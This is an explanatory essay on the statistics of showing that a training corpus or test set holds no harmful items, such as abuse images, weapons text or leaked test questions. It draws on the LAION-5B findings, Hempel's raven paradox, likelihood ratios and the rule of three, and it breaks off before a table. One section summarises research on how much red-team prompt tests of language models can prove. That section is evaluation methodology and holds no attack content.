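# How to show that a training corpus or test set contains no instances of a harmful property

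## What does it mean to say that a dataset contains no instance of a property?

A training corpus is the text, images or other material from which a machine-learning model learns. Developers collect much of it automatically from the public web, and it soon grows too large for anyone to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models on a corpus of 409,935,485 documents. A test set is a far smaller collection of questions or tasks that developers keep apart from the corpus and use to measure what the trained model can do.

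Nobody wants a corpus to contain illegal images, above all child sexual abuse material, or text that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Copies of test questions do a different kind of damage, because a model trained on them can answer them from memory. Researchers call this contamination. *SITO* (2026), a test of commercial software that screens messages for harm, comes with a request to keep it out of training data, since a test set that a model has trained on "no longer measures anything".

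The target property is the feature that someone claims is absent from the dataset. An instance is an item that has this property, and a clean item is one that someone has checked and found to lack it.

Most public claims that a dataset lacks a property come with little supporting detail. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged the result. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a dataset does not include certain information as an unsolved research question. Even a successful demonstration would cover only the dataset examined, and the developer might have trained the model on a different one.

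### Refuting and establishing

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION later stressed that it had applied "rigorous filters" for illegal content before the release, although its paper *LAION-5B* (2022) had already said that automated filters were far from perfect and that harmful images would probably get through. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in the dataset to known or likely child sexual abuse material. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, his team did not view the images but compared their digital fingerprints (hashes) with databases of known material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

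LAION (2024) puts those 1,008 links at 0.000017% of the dataset, or about one link in 5.8 million. LAION still withdrew the dataset the same day, and Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of it had such material too, barring extraordinary precautions. Any one of the links would have been enough to refute a claim of absence, regardless of what the billions of other links led to.

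To establish that a property is absent, someone has to check every item and overlook no instance. Even a very accurate reader can miss some. Suppose a corpus holds 100 instances and a reader spots each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The probability that the reader catches all 100 is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one instance remains in the corpus.

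Even when a dataset is small enough to check every item, the check can miss something. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether models trained on prompts about harassment would then refuse prompts about chemical and biological weapons. The training prompts therefore had to be free of chemical and biological content. Two AI models, Claude and Gemini, each judged all 700 candidate prompts, and the researchers removed the 2 that the screening flagged and picked 500 of the rest. This makes it likely that the trained models never saw such content during training. The researchers write that it "guarantees" this, but that would require that no prompt slipped past both judges, and two language models may well miss the same prompts.

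### None, few, or rare

An invented corpus of 100 million documents makes it easier to keep apart three claims that people often run together. Let the target property be weapons-relevant text. A developer might say any of the following:

- The corpus contains no instances.
- The corpus contains fewer than *m* instances, where *m* is a tolerated count that the developer fixes in advance.
- The prevalence, meaning the share of documents that are instances, lies below a stated rate.

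Claiming "fewer than *m*" instances with *m* = 1 means claiming none. Multiplying a rate by the size of the corpus gives a count, which can be large even when the rate is low. A rate below one in a million would still allow up to 99 weapons-relevant documents in the invented corpus and more than 5,800 links in LAION-5B. When LAION searched its dataset again with longer lists of known material, it found 2,236 suspect links, or 0.000038%. By that count LAION-5B would have met a one-in-a-million standard, but LAION still had to take it off the web.

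How strong a claim the developer needs depends on the harm. A single illegal image is enough to break the law. A small amount of test-set contamination matters less. The public biology exam on which O'Brien and colleagues tested their models has 1,273 questions, so ten leaked questions could raise a model's score by at most 0.8 percentage points. Weapons-relevant text falls between these cases and is harder to assess by counting, because a count treats all documents alike, while one good protocol may matter more than a thousand vague documents.

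Statistical audits support weaker claims than "the corpus contains no instances." In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) derive upper limits on what a filter missed. An auditor can certify, at a stated confidence, that the filter missed fewer than *m* items or that the missed share is below some rate. A developer who relies on such a certificate to announce that the corpus "contains no" dangerous text is claiming more than the audit showed.

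### Who decides what counts

Whether a dataset contains no instances of a property always depends on the criterion for counting an instance. O'Brien and colleagues used "biothreat proxy knowledge" as their criterion rather than trying to define text that would help a bioterrorist. This is the kind of knowledge that the public exam covers, which is biology related to weapons but harmless in itself, in six topics such as dual-use virology. Their stronger filter used a cruder criterion, removing every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178.

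A claim that the filtered corpus contains zero harmful documents can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that no document contains two or more listed terms, which is true barring a software fault, because the filter removed exactly those documents. It can mean that no document contains proxy knowledge, which is less certain, because the term list caught about 98% of such documents in labelled test collections. Or it can mean that no document would be of real use to someone building a weapon, which the term list cannot determine. Anyone who reports "zero" should say which kind of document they counted.

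Borderline cases make it harder to show that a dataset contains no harmful documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an automatic classifier to remove weapons-related documents from training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), they describe what remained as "only harmless content (as determined by the classifier)", acknowledging that the claim depends on the classifier's judgment. They point out that some general scientific information helps both legitimate and malicious users, and they leave open how well a filter can isolate the harmful part. Two competent judges may disagree about whether one such document is harmful. That disagreement has a negligible effect on an estimate of prevalence in a corpus of 100 million documents, but it can determine whether a claim of zero instances is true, so the strictest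 claim is also the most vulnerable to disputes over definition.

LAION ran into this twice while cleaning its dataset. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that keeps lists of known abuse material, first supplied 1.5 million image fingerprints, and LAION found 11 matches. A month later the foundation supplied a broader list of 2.2 million, which included composite "grid" images and pictures whose illegality is not self-evident. The total rose to 18, with one of the additions found by matching web addresses, even though no link in the dataset had changed. Then Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might expose private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but it removed every link that matched the report. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the number of links removed is not a count of instances.

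### Items and collections

Unlike the properties discussed so far, some belong only to the collection and not to any single item. *PASS* (2021) documents a set of 1.4 million photographs that its makers "verified to not contain humans, human parts and disturbing content". In principle, one can test that claim photograph by photograph, though "disturbing" leaves far more room for judgment than "human" does. The makers also capped the number of pictures from any one user at 80. Checking that limit requires counting pictures by user, because no photograph can break it alone. Similarly, checking that a dataset contains no duplicates requires comparing items with each other.

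Copies of test questions fall between the two. A document either reproduces a question or does not, so the property belongs to single items, but a reader can recognise it only by comparing the document with the test set. The distinction matters because nearly all methods for showing absence check items one at a time. Such checks do not test whether individually harmless documents can together teach a model something harmful.

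### What a filter leaves behind

Nobody can read 100 million documents, so developers use a filter, a program that examines each item and marks the suspicious ones. It may use a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or a large language model with instructions. The marked items form the flagged set, which the developer usually deletes. The model trains on the remaining items, called the unflagged set.

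In the invented corpus the filter flags 5 million documents and leaves 95 million. Every document then falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Found instance | Missed instance | Unknown |
| Not an instance | False positive | Correctly passed | Unknown |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 95,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The developer knows the bottom row for certain, because counting flags requires no judgement about content. The four cells stay unknown until someone examines documents. A false positive is a flagged item that is not an instance. Recall is the share of all instances that the filter finds, so it depends on both cells of the top row, one of which lies in the set that the developer is about to declare clean.

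A flagged item is not necessarily an instance of the property. In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material from data it had gathered for training AI. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the company had scanned the data for matches with known images, had removed the material before training, and had deliberately set the threshold so low that a high percentage of the matches were false positives. The reports had a box labelled "Generative AI" ticked. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the press and the public believed for six months that 380,000 of these reports were about AI-generated abuse images. None of them were, and many apparently did not involve abuse material at all.

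Small percentages of missed items mislead in the other direction. *RARE* (2026) describes a benchmark for document retrieval in which a language model filtered out faulty material in two stages. Eight researchers re-judged 480 items. They found 77 faulty items in one stage, of which the filter had caught 69 (a recall of 89.6%), and 73 in the other, of which it had caught 61 (83.6%). The paper stresses that the filter missed "only" 20 of 480 items, or 4.2%. But most of the 480 items were sound, and including them in the denominator makes the miss rate look small. The filter missed 20 of the 150 faulty items, more than one in eight.

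Even the recall figures don't carry over to real corpora, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items, whereas real filters flag a small minority. If a filter flagged 5% of a corpus, as in the invented one, and the share of faulty items in each group stayed the same, recall for the better stage would drop from 89.6% to about 31%. The unflagged group has only a few faulty items per hundred, but it would be 19 times as large as the flagged group.

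### Three ways of checking

The most direct check is to read the dataset's items and look for the target property. For large corpora, a model usually does the reading, and often an inexpensive one. Chen and colleagues got their best accuracy in trials from a large language model, but it was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier there. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence about false positives, but it doesn't show how many instances the classifier missed, and a claim of absence depends on that number.

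Another approach is to search the dataset for known instances. LAION compared fingerprints of its entries with 16.2 million fingerprints from the British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and more from Thiel, so nobody had to open an image. The *SITO* files carry a marker string so that a developer can search a corpus for the string instead of for every question. Such searches are fast and can cover every item, but they find only what somebody has already listed or marked. LAION carefully describes the cleaned dataset as free of links known to its two partners as of July 2024. In the same announcement, however, it calls 2,236 an upper limit on suspected links in the original dataset, which does not follow. Many of those links are probably dead, so fewer may be live, but an image that no organisation had yet catalogued could not have produced a match. Anthropic said in its statement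 for the report on Amazon that it searches its training data and has not reported any such material from it. This is also compatible with the data containing material that nobody has listed.

The remaining option is to sample what the filter let through. The auditor draws documents at random from the 95 million, has people judge them, and calculates how many missed instances the unflagged set could still hold. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's version requires that the developer finalize the filter before anyone sees the auditor's labels, and that the labels be correct. The second condition is hard to meet for borderline documents on which judges disagree. If both conditions hold and every sampled document is clean, the auditor has an upper limit on the number of missed instances, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state explicitly that the unflagged set may still contain some.

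## When is an item without the property evidence that no item has it?

Suppose an auditor draws one of the 95 million documents that the filter let through in the invented corpus, reads it and finds nothing harmful. She has learned something about that document, but it is harder to say whether she has learned anything about the others. Philosophers of science have long debated this kind of inference, usually with ravens as the example.

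### Hempel's ravens

In "Studies in the Logic of Confirmation" (1945), the logician Carl Gustav Hempel examined when an observation supports a general statement such as "all ravens are black". He started from two principles that seem plausible. The first, from Jean Nicod, is that an object that is both F and G supports the statement that every F is G, so a black raven supports "all ravens are black". The second, the equivalence condition, is that whatever supports a statement also supports any logically equivalent statement.

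"All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", since each is false only if some raven is not black. A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by Nicod's criterion it supports the second statement. By the equivalence condition it then also supports the first, which means that looking at shoes could provide evidence about the colour of ravens. Hempel's own examples, as *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes* quotes them, were "any red pencil, any green leaf"; the shoe comes from a later exchange with the statistician I. J. Good. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum, a Polish logician, had already published the argument in 1940 and credited it to Hempel.

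Hempel accepted the conclusion and tried to explain why it sounds absurd. Suppose someone tests the statement that all sodium salts burn yellow by holding a piece of ice in a flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. This seems to teach us nothing about sodium salts, but only because we already knew that ice contains none. If the experimenter had tested an unidentified lump, seen no yellow, and later found by analysis that it contained no sodium salt, most people would agree that the statement had passed a small test.

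Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, think that Hempel was right about this but that his own theory contradicts him. In that theory, evidence that supports a statement by itself still supports it whatever else one knows, so knowing in advance that the lump is ice should make no difference. In probability theory, by contrast, learning that an unknown object is a white non-raven can raise the probability that all ravens are black, even if learning the colour of an object already known to be a shoe does not.

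The paradox carries over to a dataset D if "raven" becomes "item in D" and "black" becomes "harmless".

| | Ravens | Dataset D |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | All ravens are black | No item in D is harmful |
| Equivalent claim | Everything non-black is a non-raven | Everything harmful lies outside D |
| Supports the claim by Nicod's criterion | A black raven | A clean item in D |
| Supports the equivalent claim | A white shoe | A harmful document outside D |
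| Refutes both | A white raven | A harmful item in D |

A weapons manual that turns out not to be in the corpus is the counterpart of the white shoe in the raven paradox. The manual seems more plausible as evidence than the shoe does, and the Bayesian treatment of the paradox explains why.

### The Bayesian answers and their assumptions

Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities, and say that an observation supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Most Bayesians who have written about the ravens, from Hosiasson-Lindenbaum onwards, accept that the shoe supports "all ravens are black" but think the support is so small that people mistake it for none.

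Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, calculates how much an object that is neither black nor a raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. If the object was drawn at random from everything there is, then on the usual assumptions it multiplies the probability of the claim by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability that a randomly drawn non-black object is a raven. Non-black things outnumber ravens so heavily that *s* is practically zero and the factor is practically 1.

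For a dataset, *s* is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful document lies in D. This may not be small, because a corpus that includes much of the public web may also include much of the harmful text on it. If *s* were 0.1, finding one harmful document outside D would raise the probability that the corpus is clean from 50% to about 56%, far more than seeing a white shoe could raise the probability that all ravens are black.

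Vranas questions one of the usual assumptions, that learning "all ravens are black" should not change one's estimate of the proportion of black things. He proves that the standard answer needs this to hold at least approximately, but he found only one argument for it in print. In it, James Woodward reasons from the premise that learning that all masses obey the inverse square law should not change one's estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas replies that anyone who doubts the assumption will doubt this premise too. He is also unpersuaded by Richard Swinburne's argument that the estimated proportion of black things should rise. He thinks it may change or stay the same, so one can rationally decline to count the shoe as support. Paul Horwich, another Bayesian, noticed in 1982 that on the same assumption a black object that is not a raven counts slightly against the hypothesis, and called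 this a minor embarrassment. Vranas does not find it embarrassing, because that effect is also minute.

For a dataset D, the assumption is that learning D is clean should not change one's estimate of how much harmful text exists. This is doubtful for a raw web crawl. If 100 million pages collected with little or no selection contain no weapons manual, such manuals are probably rarer than one thought. The assumption is easier to accept for a heavily filtered corpus, because the filter explains the absence of harmful text.

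Fitelson and Hawthorne do without the assumption and give an exact condition under which a black raven supports the hypothesis more than a white shoe does. In the simplest case, where the ratio of non-black things to ravens is the same whether or not all ravens are black, the raven gives more support if and only if non-black things outnumber ravens. The condition only compares the two, so the raven, the shoe or both could still count against the hypothesis. The advantage of a single raven is small, but it grows with the number observed. If we expect 95% of ravens to be black if not all are, a black raven leaves the odds of the hypothesis about 1.05 times as high as a white shoe would, and a hundred black ravens leave them 169 times as high as a hundred white shoes would.

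For a dataset, the inequality is usually reversed. D may have 100 million items, while perhaps thousands of harmful documents exist. Harmful documents are then the smaller class, so by Fitelson and Hawthorne's condition, finding one outside D is better evidence that D contains none than finding one clean item inside D.

Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, objects that people see vastly more non-black non-ravens than ravens, so negligible amounts of support for "all ravens are black" may add up. On the standard assumptions they do. For someone who expects half of all ravens to be black if the hypothesis is false, the shoes, leaves and tables seen per black raven together provide about 72% as much support as the raven itself. Karmon concludes that a non-black non-raven must provide no support at all. Whether or not that is right about ravens, accumulation is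 not a problem for an auditor, whose method is to add up items that each provide very little evidence.

She also has an advantage over the philosophers, who consider an object drawn at random from the whole universe. She can choose where to draw from, and if she draws from D, she doesn't need to estimate how much harmful text exists elsewhere.

### How the item was chosen

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence from a check is. It is the probability of the result if D contains instances, divided by the probability of that result if D contains none. Multiplying the odds that instances are present by this ratio gives the new odds. A result with a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of absence, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

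Suppose D has 1,000 items and contains either no instance or exactly one, which could be any of the 1,000. An auditor draws one item at random and finds it clean. This result was certain if D has no instance and had a probability of 999/1,000 if D has one, so the ratio is 0.999. If she reads 500 distinct random items and all are clean, the ratio is 0.5, because a single instance would have a probability of one half of being among the 500 she did not read. If she put each item back before drawing again, 500 clean draws would give a ratio of about 0.61, because she would read some items more than once.

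Now suppose she picks an item that a colleague has already certified as clean, and confirms that it is clean. The result is certain whether or not D contains an instance elsewhere, so the ratio is 1. She could repeat this with 500 certified items and still learn nothing. Vranas similarly argues that the colour of an object drawn from a collection of known non-ravens is irrelevant because it cannot falsify the hypothesis.

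Some checks would find nothing even if the corpus contained many instances, so a clean result from them is little or no evidence of absence. For example, a developer might delete every document that a filter flags, run the same filter on what is left, and report zero hits. The second run would have returned zero however many instances the filter missed the first time. Searching a folder of Chinese documents for English terms is nearly as uninformative.

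Most poor samples provide some evidence, but less than a random sample does. If the auditor reads 500 clean items from an encyclopaedia section that would have had only a 2% chance of containing the instance, the ratio is 0.98. She has learned very little, even though she has read as many clean items as in the random sample.

She can also start with harmful documents and check whether they are in D. Suppose 50 exist in the world, one of which would be in D if the rival hypothesis is true. She picks one of the 50 at random, looks for it in D and does not find it. The ratio is 49/50, or 0.98, and on a logarithmic scale this one lookup moves the odds about twenty times as far as one random clean item does. If she has a list of 30 of the 50, and the document in D is as likely as any other to be listed, the list has a 60% chance of including it. If she looks up all 30 and finds none, the ratio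 is 0.4. She would otherwise have to read 600 random items, all clean, to get that ratio. But the assumption that the document in D is as likely as any other to be listed may be wrong, since the documents nobody has listed may be just the ones that end up in a corpus.

With even odds at the start, the probability that D contains no instance is 1 divided by 1 plus the ratio.

| Check, with nothing found | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no instance |
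|---|---|---|
| Any number of items already known to be clean | 1 | 50% |
| One random item | 0.999 | 50.03% |
| 500 items from the encyclopaedia section | 0.98 | 50.5% |
| 500 distinct random items | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| The list with a 60% chance of including the instance | 0.4 | 71.4% |
| The list and the 500 random items | 0.2 | 83.3% |
| All 1,000 items, by a reader who spots an instance 99% of the time | 0.01 | 99.0% |

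Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 for the combined check assumes that whether a document is listed is independent of whether it is in the sample. The last column also assumes even starting odds. Someone who was 90% sure that D was clean would be 94.7% sure after 500 random clean items. Two people with different starting opinions can still use the same ratio, provided they agree on the rival hypothesis.

### Laplace's formula and the weight on zero

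"Exactly one instance" is a convenient rival, but a real corpus might contain any number. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, dealt with ignorance of this sort by treating every possible proportion as equally probable. For a dataset of N items, this means giving the same prior probability to 0 instances, 1 instance, 2 instances and so on up to N. If an auditor then draws *n* distinct items at random and all are clean, the probability that the entire dataset is clean is

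(*n* + 1) / (N + 1).

The formula is usually named after Laplace, although the philosopher C. D. Broad emphasized its awkward consequences in 1918. In a dataset of two items, for example, a random item is certain to be clean if there are no instances, clean half the time if there is one, and never clean if there are two. After one clean draw, these possibilities have weights of 1, ½ and 0, so the probability that there are no instances is 1/1.5, or two thirds, which is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1). For larger datasets, the weights add up to (N + 1)/(*n* + 1) and "all clean" always has a weight of 1, so its probability is (*n* + 1)/(N + 1).

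The probability that the whole corpus is clean roughly equals the fraction of it that the auditor has read, so to be 95% sure, she has to read about 95% of it. If she reads 1,000 random documents from the invented corpus of 100 million and all 1,000 are clean, the probability that the next one is also clean is 99.9%, but the probability that the whole corpus is clean is only about 1 in 100,000.

One can object that nobody believes the prior, because it gives "no instances" the same initial probability as "exactly 41,386,207 instances", about one in 100 million for a corpus of 100 million documents. A developer who has filtered a corpus has some reason to give zero a higher probability than any other count. Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist and statistician, similarly argued that a scientific law should start with a substantial probability of its own. Suppose zero receives half of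 the prior probability and the other half is spread evenly over 1 to N. The same 1,000 clean documents now have a likelihood ratio of about 1/1,000, and the probability that the whole corpus is clean rises to 99.9%.

This strong result is suspect because the rival hypothesis was easy to rule out. Spreading the probability evenly over 1 to 100 million instances puts nearly all of it on corpora with millions of instances, and a sample of 1,000 with no instances easily rules those out. The same sample gives almost no evidence against a corpus with exactly one instance.

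| Prior belief about the number of instances | Probability of zero before the sample | After 1,000 clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers from 0 to 100 million equally probable | 0.000001% | 0.001% |
| Half on zero, half spread evenly over 1 to 100 million | 50% | 99.9% |
| Half on zero, half on exactly one | 50% | 50.0003% |

So the same thousand documents can leave a reader nearly certain that the corpus is dirty, nearly certain that it is clean, or undecided. The third row best fits a corpus that has been through a competent filter, since the filter will have removed any large number of instances and the remaining worry is that a handful are left. A developer who reports a 99.9% probability of "none" from a small sample has probably assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a corpus with any instances would have a great many.

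### A clean item that counts against the claim

A clean item can even be evidence that some other item has the property, whereas in the cases so far it was at worst uninformative. Good showed this in *The White Shoe is a Red Herring* (1967). He imagined that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no ravens of another colour, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, because it has ten times as many black ravens. If we started out thinking the two worlds equally probable, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

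Hempel objected that Good had assumed a great deal of knowledge about the two worlds, and that Nicod's criterion was about evidence considered by itself. Good then tried to construct a case without background knowledge, about an infinitely intelligent newborn baby, which Fitelson and Hawthorne call "rather lame". They credit Patrick Maher with the first convincing counterexample of that kind, in 2004. The dispute hardly matters for an audit, because auditors always know something about where a corpus came from.

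The same thing can happen with a corpus. A company has lost track of which of two builds of a corpus it used. Build A contains 100 harmless virology papers and a million harmless documents on other subjects. Build B contains the same million documents, 1,000 harmless virology papers and one weapons protocol. An auditor draws a document at random and gets a harmless virology paper. This multiplies the odds that the corpus contains the weapons protocol by about ten, because harmless virology papers are about ten times as common in Build B, so drawing one suggests that the company used that build.

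If she writes down only "clean" and discards the paper, the evidence changes direction and slightly favours the build without the protocol. A clean document of some kind is certain under build A and almost certain under build B, so "clean" alone has a ratio just under 1, while the full observation has a ratio of about 10. An audit that reports "1,000 documents read, 0 harmful" omits this kind of information. A reader would want to know if forty of the thousand came from a forum where people discuss nerve agents, even if all forty were innocuous.

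### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

People who distrust clean audits like to quote the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used it as the title of a short note in the *British Medical Journal* in 1995. They objected to calling a clinical trial "negative", as if it had shown no difference between two treatments, when it had only failed to find a statistically significant one. Many such trials enrolled too few patients to detect a difference large enough to matter.

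Likelihood ratios show when the complaint is justified. Suppose a small trial has a 20% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The probability of finding nothing is then 80% if the difference is real and 95% if it is not, a ratio of 0.84. For a larger trial with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the ratio would be 0.21. Finding nothing is therefore a little evidence of absence in the small trial and a fair amount in the large one.

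As a general rule, though, the saying is false. If finding an instance would raise the probability that D contains instances, then searching and finding none must lower it, because the current probability is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued this in 2009 using fossils. Failing to find an intermediate form between two species is evidence that it never existed, as long as the search had some chance of finding it. The evidence may be very weak, since most organisms leave no fossils. Sober also used the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a net that cannot hold fish below a certain size. Catching only large fish in such a net is not evidence about whether the lake contains small ones.

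Some of the saying's appeal comes from an ambiguity. "We have no evidence that the corpus contains such material" can mean that someone searched well and found nothing, or that nobody searched. A good search that finds nothing may give a low likelihood ratio, but without a search there is no result to calculate one from. Developers rarely describe how they searched, as O'Brien and colleagues complained, so an outsider often cannot tell which they mean.

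### Kaur's evidential ceiling

The same arithmetic limits what safety tests of language models can show. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) calculates this limit for tests in which evaluators send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The paper does not address the contents of datasets.

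Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, given a fixed budget for testing. For a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring possible result is no harmful replies. Kaur takes a list of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful replies at some stated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate.

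| Higher of the two harm rates | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean replies | Probability of the lower rate, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 51% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence about common harms, and Kaur criticises those who dismiss such benchmarks altogether. The same result is nearly worthless for rare harms, because a model with the higher rate would usually have produced a clean result too. Changing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1 in 100 and 46,049 at 1 in 10,000. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000. Scoring the same replies in a more elaborate way does not help, because processing a result cannot add information to it.

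Kaur's safer hypothesis is that the rate of harm is halved, not zero. A claim of absence needs a comparison with zero, which makes clean replies slightly stronger evidence. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio for 520 clean replies drops from 0.77 to 0.59. The choice of hypotheses also produces an effect like Good's raven. At a rate of 1 in 100, about five harmful replies are expected in 520, and half as many at the lower rate, so a single harmful reply favours the safer hypothesis.

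The limit applies to repeated prompts from a fixed list, and a more discriminating test can do better. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, the ratio is 0.11, and a passive list at 1 in 1,000 would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match it. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, the ratio after a failure is 1. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator has to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the rate. Someone searching a corpus could do the equivalent by planting known instances in it and counting how many the search recovers.

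Kaur concedes that the harm rates are assumptions, so the figures describe the design of a test, not the safety of any model. The figures also hold only if the prompts are independent, and benchmark writers often produce many variants from one template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between replies to the same template, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The same problem arises when an auditor samples whole websites from a corpus, because the pages of a site tend to be harmful or harmless together. Drawing individual documents at random avoids it.

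An auditor can read every item in a dataset, but she can't test a model on every prompt because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Each clean item she reads leaves fewer places for an instance to be. In the dataset of 1,000 items with one possible instance, the ratio falls to 0.1 after 900 clean items and to 0.001 after 999. Once she has read everything, the only doubt left is whether she would have recognised an instance.

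## What does a random sample with no instances show?

Audit reports usually give an upper limit on the number of instances, which is the most the corpus could contain before a sample with none would be surprising. They give this limit rather than the probability that the corpus is clean because that probability depends on what the auditor believed before she sampled it. The limit depends on the size of the sample, how the auditor drew it and how reliably she recognizes instances, so people with different starting opinions can agree on it.

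### The rule of three

Let *p* be the prevalence of instances in the corpus. A document drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor looks for the prevalence at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

At any higher prevalence, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no instances, so the auditor rules those prevalences out. Statisticians call this limit an exact binomial bound. When *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 3,000 clean documents, the exact limit is 0.0998% and the approximation gives 0.1%. Even for 20 documents, the two are close, at 14% and 15%. The 3 is also the number of instances the auditor would expect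 in her sample if the prevalence were at the limit.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" By 1995, many surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule by applying it to well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 according to the largest series and 12 in 100 according to the smallest. Eypasch and colleagues add that the limit is higher for the small series only because it included fewer patients, not because the operation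 was more dangerous.

If a random sample of 3,000 documents from the invented corpus of 100 million contains no instances, the corpus could still contain up to about 100,000. The upper limit on the rate would be the same for any corpus much larger than the sample, but the limit on the count grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. With the same sample result, a corpus of one million documents could contain up to about 1,000 instances, and a corpus of one billion could contain up to about a million.

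### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, whatever the true prevalence is, at most 5% of the samples an auditor might draw would give a limit below it. This is different from a 95% probability that this corpus's prevalence is below the limit.

Suppose that before sampling she had good reason to be 99% sure that the prevalence was 0.2%, twice the limit she would publish, and gave the remaining 1% probability to zero. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about one in 400 samples of 3,000 contains no instances. After drawing such a sample, she should still think it about 20% probable that the prevalence is 0.2%. Had she started with Laplace's assumption that every prevalence is equally probable, the probability that the prevalence was below the limit would have been almost exactly 95%. People who take the limit to mean that the prevalence has a 95% probability of being below it are making an assumption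 like his, usually without saying so.

The limit is also a poor estimate of the prevalence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire when someone uses them in a further calculation, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative." Suppose an auditor reads 300 documents from one corpus and finds no instances, which gives a limit of 1%. She reads 3,000 from a second corpus and finds one instance, which gives an estimate of 0.03%. A developer choosing between the two who treats both figures as estimates would conclude that the property is thirty times as common in the first corpus, although only the second is known to contain an instance.

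Adding limits together makes the result even more pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point about combining risks in medicine. If an auditor divides the invented corpus into ten equal parts and reads 300 clean documents from each, the ten limits of 1% add up to a million possible instances. Treated as one sample of 3,000, the same readings give a limit of 100,000. The first figure would be right only if all ten parts were at their limits, and the chance of drawing ten clean samples would then be far below 5%.

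### Ruling out a number of instances

An auditor normally draws documents without replacement, so she can calculate the limit directly as a count.

Suppose a corpus of N documents contains *m* instances and she reads *n* documents chosen at random. The probability that a given instance is outside her sample is 1 − *n*/N. If that one is outside, the next is slightly less likely to be outside too, since one of the unread places is already taken. The probability that all *m* are outside is therefore at most (1 − *n*/N)<sup>*m*</sup>. To keep this at or below a chosen error probability δ, she needs

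*n* = N(1 − δ<sup>1/*m*</sup>).

If she reads that many documents and finds no instances, she can rule out *m* or more instances in the corpus. A corpus with that many would pass this test with probability at most δ. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give this formula for the documents that a filter let through, and they prove that no procedure can achieve this with far fewer readings. The formula also applies to a whole corpus. The middle column below shows its values for N = 100 million and δ = 5%. The right-hand column assumes that the reader spots only 80% of the instances she reads.

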